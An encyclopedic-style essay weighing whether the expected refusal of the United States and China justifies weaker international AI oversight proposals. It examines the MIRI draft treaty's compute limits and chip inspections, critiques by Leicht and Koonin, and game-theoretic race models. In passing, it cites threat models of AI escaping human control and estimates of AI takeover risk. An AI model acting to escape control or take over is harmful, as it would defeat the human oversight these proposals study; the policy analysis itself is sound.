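# Whether expected refusal by powerful states justifies weaker proposals for international AI oversight

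## What is proposed and what the objection says

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that states jointly monitor, and in stricter versions restrict, the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers, campaigners and some officials have proposed many forms of it, from an emergency line between two capitals to a treaty that would stop the training of larger models worldwide. A common objection to the stricter proposals is that the United States and China, where most of the leading systems come from, will never accept them. People who agree with that prediction disagree about what advocates should do. Some think they should propose something weaker, some think they should keep proposing what the danger requires, and others would take small steps now and keep a full treaty ready for when governments change their minds.

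The case for oversight rests on two dangers. People might use advanced AI to do harm, for instance by designing biological weapons or attacking computer networks, or the systems themselves might escape human control. Governments at the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognised the possibility of “serious, even catastrophic harm” (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). A country could regulate its own developers, but those abroad would carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On those estimates, a country that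 holds back alone causes a short delay and loses its lead, so developers who would all prefer a slower pace may keep racing.

An agreement is *binding* when it creates obligations under international law. Much of what governments announce about AI creates no such obligations. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned no treaty and no way for either side to check on the other. *Verification* is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others comply, for example through satellite images, declared inventories or visits by inspectors. An *oversight body* is an international organisation with authority to monitor or inspect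 AI development and to report violations or act on them. States can have one of these without the others. For example, they can bind themselves to a rule that nobody checks, or open their laboratories to inspectors without any legal duty to do so.

### From an incident line to a limit on training

The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function, including scientific consensus-building, emergency response, joint research and the enforcement of restrictions. Ordering the proposals by how much a state gives up by joining is more useful for the question of refusal.

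A dialogue or an incident channel requires the least of governments. In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a communication channel for serious incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two items in *Urgent* (2026). By November, the two sides planned to share testing methods and set up a direct alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These arrangements did not limit what either country's companies may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell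 the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

A scientific panel would require a little more from states. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the state of knowledge and leaves policy to governments. *International AI Institutions*, by Ho and others, includes a proposal for an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would develop a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Such a panel would not carry out inspections. Its supporters hope that states will find it easier to agree on a response if they share an understanding of the danger. Critics doubt that a panel would produce that shared understanding. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC,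 experts agree less about AI risks than about the climate, and much of the data a panel would need is hard for outside researchers to get.

An inspectorate gives foreign officials the right to inspect a state's facilities. The standard model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites to verify that states comply with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under some of the proposals Wasil discusses, an AI counterpart would monitor advanced chips and verify that their owners use them for safe purposes, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors gather and weigh evidence, and the agency reports any violations they find to the UN Security Council and leaves the response to states.

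The most far-reaching proposal is an enforced limit on AI training. States would accept a limit on what anyone in their territory may develop, let inspectors check compliance, and agree in advance on the consequences for those who break it.

### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a detailed example of an enforced limit. It is a draft treaty, with a commentary on its articles, meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Artificial superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect that learning to build it safely could take decades.

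The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each would hold a veto over the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would run the system day to day. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft therefore leaves the two countries in charge of the institution that would oversee them. If either refused, it would be objecting mainly to the restrictions and inspections, since it could not be outvoted on the Council.

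The central restriction concerns training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. Its scale is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Member states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the code and data beforehand and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need approval. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Companies had already exceeded these limits by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were above the 10²⁴ limit in the middle of that year. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes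 dangerous, and because better methods over time let developers achieve more with a run of the same size.

The limit depends on knowing where the chips are, because inspectors can't see a training run from outside a building. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find such clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would then update a register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

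The figure of sixteen follows from how slowly a cluster of that size computes. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running continuously, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that kept to small, undeclared clusters could therefore break the ban only very slowly, unless it linked several together, which the draft also forbids.

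Inspectors would check what the chips in the declared facilities are doing, especially whether they are training new models or only running finished ones. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might do some of the checking and allow fewer visits.

The last main component is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they include one because methods improve so quickly. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces today, and a fixed ceiling would do little to limit capability. The coalition would therefore prohibit work on more capable general-purpose models, and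 on anything that would make verification harder, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It would check compliance through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. It still looks like the weakest part of the verification, because a new training method, unlike a data centre, can exist entirely in a few people's heads.

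Members would respond to states that stay outside or cheat with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then with sanctions, and as a last resort by acting to disrupt those states' AI projects themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would forgo some useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs.

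### The refusal objection

A government reading that list of costs has obvious reasons to say no. The argument that people build on this expectation, here called the refusal objection, usually comes as a single sentence, but it has four steps:

1. International control of AI fails unless the powerful states take part.
2. The powerful states will refuse any oversight body strong enough to control AI.
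3. Nobody should propose what the states that matter will refuse.
4. So advocates should weaken their proposals until those states would accept them.

“Powerful states” here means the states whose absence would leave most of the leading AI development uncontrolled, at present the United States and China.

Few people on any side reject the first step. Scher and colleagues base their whole design on it, and the record of existing inspectorates supports it. Wasil describes the case of Iran, whose secret nuclear programme was exposed by whistleblowers. IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation, sanctions followed, and under a deal that took effect in 2016 Iran accepted extensive inspections in return for relief. Two years later the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions, which badly weakened the deal. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found Syria in violation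 in 2021, it suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia backed Syria, and stricter measures failed in the Security Council. These cases are more about enforcement than inspection. In Iran the inspectors established the facts, but the consequences depended on the great powers. An AI inspectorate that neither the United States nor China had joined would be worse off, because it could not inspect most of what it was meant to monitor.

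The second step is the prediction that powerful states will refuse, and for now it looks sound. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that neither government was worried enough, as of mid-2025, to agree to a halt. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper again in conference proceedings the following July, they left the abstract's sentence about missing political will unchanged. In November 2026 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Scher and colleagues grant only that the governments refuse now, which is a weaker claim than that they will refuse in the future. They offer their draft as an end goal, for leaders who may come to see the danger differently.

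Unlike the first two steps, the third states what people should do, so evidence about Washington and Beijing cannot establish it without a further principle about how proposals ought to relate to likely responses. The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because an advocate could avoid proposing what states will refuse by proposing nothing. To conclude “propose something weaker”, the objector must add that states would accept some weaker agreement and that it would be worth having. The ladder of proposals shows why this addition matters. The two governments have already agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, so the objection has no force against those, but neither imposes any controls. The objection has most force against inspectorates and training limits, which would impose controls.

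People draw three conclusions from the objection, often without saying which they mean. They may be predicting that the treaty will not happen, judging that it is not what ought to be done, or advising its advocates to ask for less.

The forecast can be true while the verdict and the advice are both false. Suppose the boiler in a block of flats leaks carbon monoxide, and the landlord will never pay for a new one. The forecast that the landlord won't replace the boiler is correct, but the landlord still ought to replace it, because the leak is dangerous and nothing cheaper stops it. Suppose also that when tenants press for a new boiler, the landlord fits an alarm and pays for a yearly check to quieten them, but tenants who ask only for an alarm get nothing. Then the advice to ask for less is bad too.

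If the landlord instead stopped answering anyone who mentioned a new boiler but would fit an alarm for those who asked politely, the advice would be good, but the verdict would still be false. Whether the advice holds for AI depends on how the American and Chinese governments respond to large and small demands, which cannot be determined from a forecast that they will refuse the largest alone.

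## The case for proposing only what powerful states will accept

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for a new international AI body modelled on existing ones such as the IAEA. Within months, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that a nuclear weapon needs special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software. They preferred something closer to the IPCC. The following March, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single global institution had faded.

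Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance* that ambitious proposals for new institutions were out of line with geopolitical reality, for two reasons. First, no authority above states can guarantee that a rival will keep its word, which matters most for a technology that each side regards as a source of military and economic advantage. Second, the international institutions that might help have overlapping mandates and more members than their procedures can handle. Roberts and colleagues therefore wanted governments to strengthen the loose collection of bodies that already deal with AI, such as the OECD, which could supply shared expertise.

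Expected refusal is only part of this argument. Roberts and colleagues also think a central agency would be undesirable, because its mandate would quickly become outdated and large companies might capture it. They judge institutions partly by whether their procedures are democratic. That standard concerns what is desirable, and it would count against some agencies even if the United States and China were eager to join.

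Their own account of the existing bodies is discouraging, though. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to implement it. The G20's principle of fairness is so vague that the EU could cite it to justify banning facial recognition while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. States may accept such arrangements because they require so little.

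### Leicht's three forecasts

Anton Leicht, now a fellow at Carnegie, made a more pointed case in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published on 31 March 2025 in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. He was reacting to a run of disappointments. France had dropped the focus on safety from the series of AI summits that Britain started, disagreements had paralysed the G7, and the US government had nearly closed its own AI Safety Institute by accident. Policy institutes nevertheless kept designing treaties and agencies. That same month, one group had proposed an international AI organisation modelled on Intelsat, which ran early satellite communications. Leicht thinks the designers assume that some clever enough arrangement would satisfy every government, and he doubts that one exists.

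Leicht first predicts that neither the United States nor China will gain from terms the other could accept. The United States builds most of the leading models, so an agreement without it would be a "farce". But Washington could legislate at home if it wanted to change how its companies develop AI. Its demands of other countries concern manufacturing, military bases or export controls, and in 2025 it was unwilling to make even small concessions to get help from allies. An agreement led by China would fail too, because any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. Both powers would also have to expose secrets to inspectors, including their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Leicht grants that verification is becoming technically possible, but he predicts that two suspicious governments will not trust it.

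The argument overlooks that the United States might need assurance from China that Chinese developers would not race ahead while American ones held back. No American law can provide that assurance. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports an argument that the United States will eventually have to choose between a verifiable treaty and covert efforts to disrupt China's AI industry. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok shows the world what ungoverned AI looks like* quotes the stronger view of Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, that an agreement is now in every country's rational interest. Still, Washington has this reason to negotiate only if it already thinks caution is worthwhile, so the incentives that Leicht describes depend on what governments believe about the danger.

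His second forecast is that those beliefs will diverge. His evidence is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that a government that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over its tier, yet India quietly accepted the second tier, and the EU objected little to a plan that split its members between tiers. Leicht concludes that foreign ministries barely knew what was happening in AI. One episode is weak evidence for that conclusion, and it no longer holds for the leaders of the two governments that matter most. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

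The third forecast is that governments will change their minds faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act. It began as technical legislation on a marginal subject, and officials had worked out many compromises by the time AI became famous. Ministers and heads of government then took over, saw it as a matter of economic policy and security, and reopened what their advisers had settled, and the Act almost failed. Leicht expects the same to happen in a negotiation among rivals each time another government realizes what AI can do.

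This seems right about negotiations, but it weakens the prediction of refusal. If governments' priorities can change completely within months, a refusal can end as quickly as a compromise. To predict lasting refusal, Leicht would need a reason to think each awakening will push governments further from agreement, but his examples show only that awakenings are disruptive.

Events since then partly fit Leicht's account. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments were holding their first AI dialogue while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Within days, the two governments announced the standing dialogue and the incident channel. Leicht had thought Washington was unlikely to deal with anyone on AI except through hard bilateral bargaining, and the arrangement is bilateral. But its stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI,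 in which he thought the United States had little interest.

### Koonin's three constraints

Leicht's forecasts are mostly about particular governments at a particular time. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, looks for obstacles that would outlast those governments. Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, wrote the paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he thinks they cannot control the development of more capable systems worldwide, because of problems with verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI. He calls these “hard constraints”, although only the verification problem could defeat a treaty that governments and voters wanted to keep.

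On verification, Koonin argues that AI training is harder to detect than nuclear or biological weapons. Uranium enrichment plants show up on satellite images, and somebody has to mine and ship the uranium. Biological weapons leave fewer signs, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI training, he says, leaves no signs. A data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, anyone can copy the finished model in seconds, and a determined developer needs only “a credit card and a cloud account”.

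The remark about the credit card is misleading for the largest models. The MIRI draft would allow at most sixteen H100 chips to go undeclared, and a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take about eight years on that many. A developer can rent more chips, but an inspector could find them in the data centre that houses them. Inspectors would have to go inside to learn what the chips are doing, as the MIRI draft provides. Leicht asks whether governments would let them in, which is a political question. Koonin's objection will become stronger if better methods allow dangerous models to be trained on small clusters.

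Self-interest is a problem because states keep agreements while compliance is easy and abandon them when it becomes burdensome. Koonin's example is climate policy, where states have achieved far less than they promised at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris. With AI the temptation would be greater, because a state that held back could fall behind militarily as well as economically. He adds that open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian ones could cheat in secret. This last point depends on his first constraint, since secret cheating is worthwhile only if inspectors are unlikely to catch it.

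Koonin's reading of the climate record also conflicts with that of Roberts and colleagues. They regard the decentralised approach that followed the 2009 Copenhagen conference as a precedent for AI, because they think it shows that incremental work succeeds where grand bargaining stalls. Koonin lists the Paris agreement, which came out of that period, as a failure. Someone arguing for modest proposals can use only one of these readings.

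Koonin's third constraint concerns voters. Nuclear restraint required most states to give up a weapon they might never have built. A halt to AI development would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, so doctors and farmers would join the opposition, and he doubts any administration could hold out against them for long. Under the MIRI draft, people would keep existing models and narrow applications, so they would lose whatever more capable general systems would have added. That loss could be large and would grow every year. Koonin may well be right about the politics, but voters' impatience does not settle the value judgement of how much benefit people should forgo to avoid a given risk.

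Koonin concludes that governments should shape AI development instead of trying to prevent it. American developers would have to document their models' capabilities and safety problems for a government body. The government would protect critical infrastructure from attack and fund research into how models work internally. The United States would also stay at the frontier, because Koonin thinks it matters enormously who leads. This is another value judgement, and people who expect humans to lose control of advanced AI no matter who builds it will not share it.

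Internationally, Koonin would pursue narrow agreements on weapons without meaningful human control, AI help in designing biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, questions whether any such restraint would hold if nobody can verify what the most capable systems can do. An inspector who cannot tell whether computers are training a model or forecasting the weather is unlikely to be able to tell whether a laboratory is using a model to design a pathogen. DNA screening, Koonin's template, avoids this problem by checking orders at the synthesis companies, but there is no obvious equivalent for an attack on a command system.

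Koonin also judges treaties by two standards. He recommends the ban on chemical weapons as a model and describes it as “not nothing”, while conceding that states have partly violated it. A comprehensive treaty might also have some value even if states partly violated it. Niall Ferguson, writing for Hoover on the same subject, argues that the dangers justify a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control, as Koonin reports.

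### Agreements before and after a crisis

Leicht distinguishes *a priori* governance, which states set up before anyone deploys very powerful AI, from *a posteriori* governance, which they set up in response to what it does. He thinks the first is nearly impossible but expects the second to come in many small episodes. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen might bring governments together, or an arms race might become too expensive, as the naval race had before the Washington treaty of 1922. Leaders would then rush to assemble advisers and negotiate about the most urgent problem.

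He thinks researchers should prepare for that meeting by writing narrow measures in the language of the ministry that will handle them, so that leaders can adopt one part without the rest. They should also brief governments that could mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. He considers improvisation unsafe and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what leaders can produce when they ignore their experts.

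A year later, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, reached a similar view of the timing in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They argue that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible at present and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. They say that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty. They compared three crises to see what a new one might change.

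The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place. Governments responded with new capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared plan. COVID-19 was far more destructive than WannaCry, yet governments blamed one another, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues think the pandemic left few lasting arrangements for handling the next such threat. Three cases are too few to show how often crises lead to agreements, but they do show that a crisis can be severe without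 producing one.

So the advice to prepare is sound, but Leicht's reasons do not show that the prepared measures should be weak. They are reasons for texts that are short, separable and quick to adopt, and a measure on a single subject can still be very demanding. The Iran nuclear deal, which he offers as the most useful model, dealt with one country's programme and involved extensive inspections. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree beforehand on the main obligations and, in general terms, on compliance and enforcement, so that the response can be “rapid, binding”. The campaign group PauseAI is preparing for a sudden opening while demanding a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty, as it explains in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

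Leicht could answer that strict agreements need inspectors, procedures and budgets, which leaders cannot create in the middle of a crisis. Chernobyl partly supports this. The Option Space's *When have warning shots led to international* recounts how states concluded two binding conventions within five months of the reactor explosion in April 1986. The IAEA could draft them quickly because it already existed, had the experts and included the Soviet Union as a member. But the conventions covered early warning and help after an accident, which made them closer to an incident channel than to a limit on what anyone could build.

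The same history counts against waiting until after a crisis to build institutions. The IAEA had been operating for nearly three decades when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the quick governance that followed depended on that earlier work. Leicht would prepare texts and inform governments before a crisis, but he expects states to refuse the institution that could put a demanding text into effect.

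Wilkinson and colleagues also face a version of this problem, since the states they describe as deadlocked are the ones that must agree on a draft's obligations. They answer that governments can settle wording in calm times without promising to sign. They cite an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

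### What asking for too much could cost

Suppose the forecasts are right and powerful states will refuse an oversight body for years. Advocates then have a reason to ask for less only if asking for more does harm or uses up resources they need elsewhere.

The most obvious argument for proposing only what powerful states will accept is that work on other proposals is wasted. Leicht regrets that treaty designs take up so much of policy institutes' time, and Koonin says that frameworks built on comprehensive control will waste resources. But low odds of adoption aren't enough to show that the work is wasted. Suppose, using invented figures, that a modest measure has a 50% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, while a treaty has a 2% chance and would cut it by half. The expected reduction is 0.5% for the modest measure and 1% for the treaty. If the treaty's chance of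 adoption were only 0.5%, its expected reduction would be 0.25%, less than the modest measure's. Judging whether the work is wasted therefore requires estimates of both the odds and the effects, and neither Leicht nor Koonin gives any.

This reflects a disagreement about what counts as success. In March 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, Leicht returned to the subject with *Press Play To Continue*, which calls pausing AI “bad policy and worse politics”. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarises one of Leicht's arguments as the claim that centrist measures are more likely to become law. It replies that a policy succeeds if it solves the problem, and that Leicht's alternatives of transparency rules and outside audits would not. Evidence about what Congress will pass cannot settle whether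 to judge a policy by its chance of becoming law or by whether it would solve the problem.

Advocates might also lose credibility or otherwise weaken their position. In his answer to that critic, Leicht worries that people concerned about extinction could be strong enough to help make a pause popular but too weak to control its terms. They would then end up with a pause in the United States alone, which would leave their cause worse off. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* similarly fears that other interests will take over the political will that campaigners gather, and cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was created to restrain American railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition.

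Leicht's critic thinks this outcome requires an oddly precise amount of influence. A commenter on the critic's post added that the data-centre bill already included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards. Both sides are guessing about political strength, and neither offers evidence on whether ambitious demands backfire.

The third drawback is delay. Roberts and colleagues observe that climate negotiators spent decades failing to reach a central agreement before they tried a more decentralised approach, and urge governments not to repeat the mistake with AI. The warning applies best to diplomats, who can hold up a small agreement while they negotiate a large one. It is less clear that a campaigner or a researcher delays anything by publishing a draft treaty. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing announced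 their incident channel after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, so the calls evidently did not prevent this smaller step, though they may not have helped it.

Someone who expects a refusal can still state the larger aim. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that no one should expect the meeting to produce a treaty. It still urged the two governments to use the meeting to start discussing how to slow AI development.

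## The case for proposing what the risk requires

Other advocates start from the danger and ask what would avert it. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, explained this approach in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). He said a key question about any treaty is whether it prevents what people are worried about. He also asked whether countries could verify it and what it would cost, but not whether today's governments would sign it.

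### Whether a weaker agreement would be enough

Supporters of a halt argue that if only a strong agreement would keep anyone from building superintelligence, a weaker one leaves the danger in place, however many governments sign it. Similarly, if a river is about to rise four metres and the town council will pay only for a two-metre wall, the town will still flood.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today. They acknowledge that the political will is missing, but that is no reason to doubt that the agreement would work if implemented.

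The argument depends on a high estimate of the risk. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but they do not defend this view at length. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could accept their reasoning and still prefer a much milder agreement.

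It also assumes that agreements below some threshold do little. The two-metre wall is useless only if the river is sure to rise higher. If the water might rise anywhere between one and five metres, the wall will prevent some floods. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a short pause might be long enough. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they would not rely on it.

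In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes five plans that need progressively less political will. He estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under the most ambitious plan to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. He recommends working mainly on two of the less ambitious plans, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. His estimates are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the most ambitious plan is much safer than the least ambitious, and weaker measures are still worth having.

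The MIRI draft sets low limits because of uncertainty, which Scher compares to driving towards a cliff in fog. That uncertainty also means nobody can say exactly how strict a treaty has to be. The limit on undeclared clusters was about eight H100 chips in the August talk and sixteen by November. Scher and colleagues also considered whether states should dismantle AI chips altogether, which would give more warning if a country broke the agreement, but let states keep them as a compromise between “political viability and efficacy”. So even the MIRI draft made some allowance for what governments might accept. Scher and colleagues can consistently say that acceptability may help to choose among agreements that would work, but cannot make an inadequate one work.

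Their claim that the draft is sufficient also holds only for a limited time. Scher said in 2025 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model, so a treaty could restrict training and let people keep running existing systems. The paper warns that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors will have to control its use too, which is more intrusive. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty negotiated now might therefore need stricter terms than the 2025 draft, and the terms needed could become stricter with each year that states refuse.

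### Whether refusal is in a state's interest

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that a government that understood superintelligence would not want it. In Miotti's view, no country gains if anyone builds a technology that could overpower every government and wipe out humanity. If so, governments refuse because they have misjudged the danger, and they could change their minds. Miotti acknowledges “minimal appetite in Washington” for international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation.

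The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would require the most from the countries in the lead. Scher thinks a ban is easier in another way, because a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the same view in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer that no nation that understood the threat would reject one. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the real odds are far worse. But the 10% estimate their MIRI colleagues cite is much closer to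 5% than to certainty, so leaders who adopted it might still choose to race, unless they cared far more about avoiding extinction than about beating their rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much more states would have to care about a catastrophe to choose pausing over racing. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely has a value of 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

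A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the states are evenly matched, losing is worth 0, and a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. Suppose also that one racing state creates a 15% chance of catastrophe and two create a 20% chance. Each state then faces these payoffs:

| A state's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.4 − 0.2C |

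Pausing is better for a state when C is above about 2.3 if its rival pauses, but only when C is above 8 if its rival races. So both states race when C is below about 2.3, and both pause when it is above 8. In between, each does best by copying the other. For example, if a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good (C = 5), the states could either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

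Roussel and colleagues call the middle case a world of “Trust”. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it best describes a race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. Their fuller model adds a case in which one state is well ahead. The leader may then pause while the other races, hoping to overtake it. Although two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, the group grants that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited.

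Miotti's argument needs more than a shared fear of extinction, because two governments that both prefer a mutual pause could still cheat if each suspects the other. Miotti proposes verification to address this, and he thinks it is practical because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them.

### Enforcement inside China

Even a government that wants a treaty to succeed has to enforce it on its own officials and companies. Treaty plans often don't address how difficult this could be in China. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* includes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators who are independent of politics and can shut down projects or dissolve companies.

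China's political system does not give regulators that independence. In 2020 its securities regulator blocked the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after public criticism of financial regulation by the company's founder, Jack Ma, alarmed central authorities. A regulator that follows political leaders' wishes may also hold back when they want it to.

Local governments create a different problem because their leaders advance by delivering growth and investment, and a successful AI laboratory brings both. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Officials might similarly protect an AI laboratory by delaying inspections or overlooking a training run.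 A company could also train several models below the legal limit and combine them later.

The MIRI draft has this difficulty too. Scher expects inspectors to find large data centres easily, but for smaller ones he partly relies on owners obeying a law that requires them to report their chips. He admits that it would be hard for another country to check whether China had enforced that law.

But these weaknesses are a reason to ask for more, including foreign inspectors on site and direct involvement by the central government. A modest agreement based on self-reporting would depend even more on the same regulators and local officials. China already accepts some of this in civil nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. AI laboratories would be harder to open to inspectors, because they hold more commercial and military secrets.

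### Forecasts that help to cause a refusal

When each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, predicting a refusal can help cause it. If American officials keep hearing that China will never stop, they have a reason to race, and Chinese officials who see them racing have a reason to do the same. According to MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

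Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could provoke a race in this way. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended developing AI that matches human abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Trump has since declared, “WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!” But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

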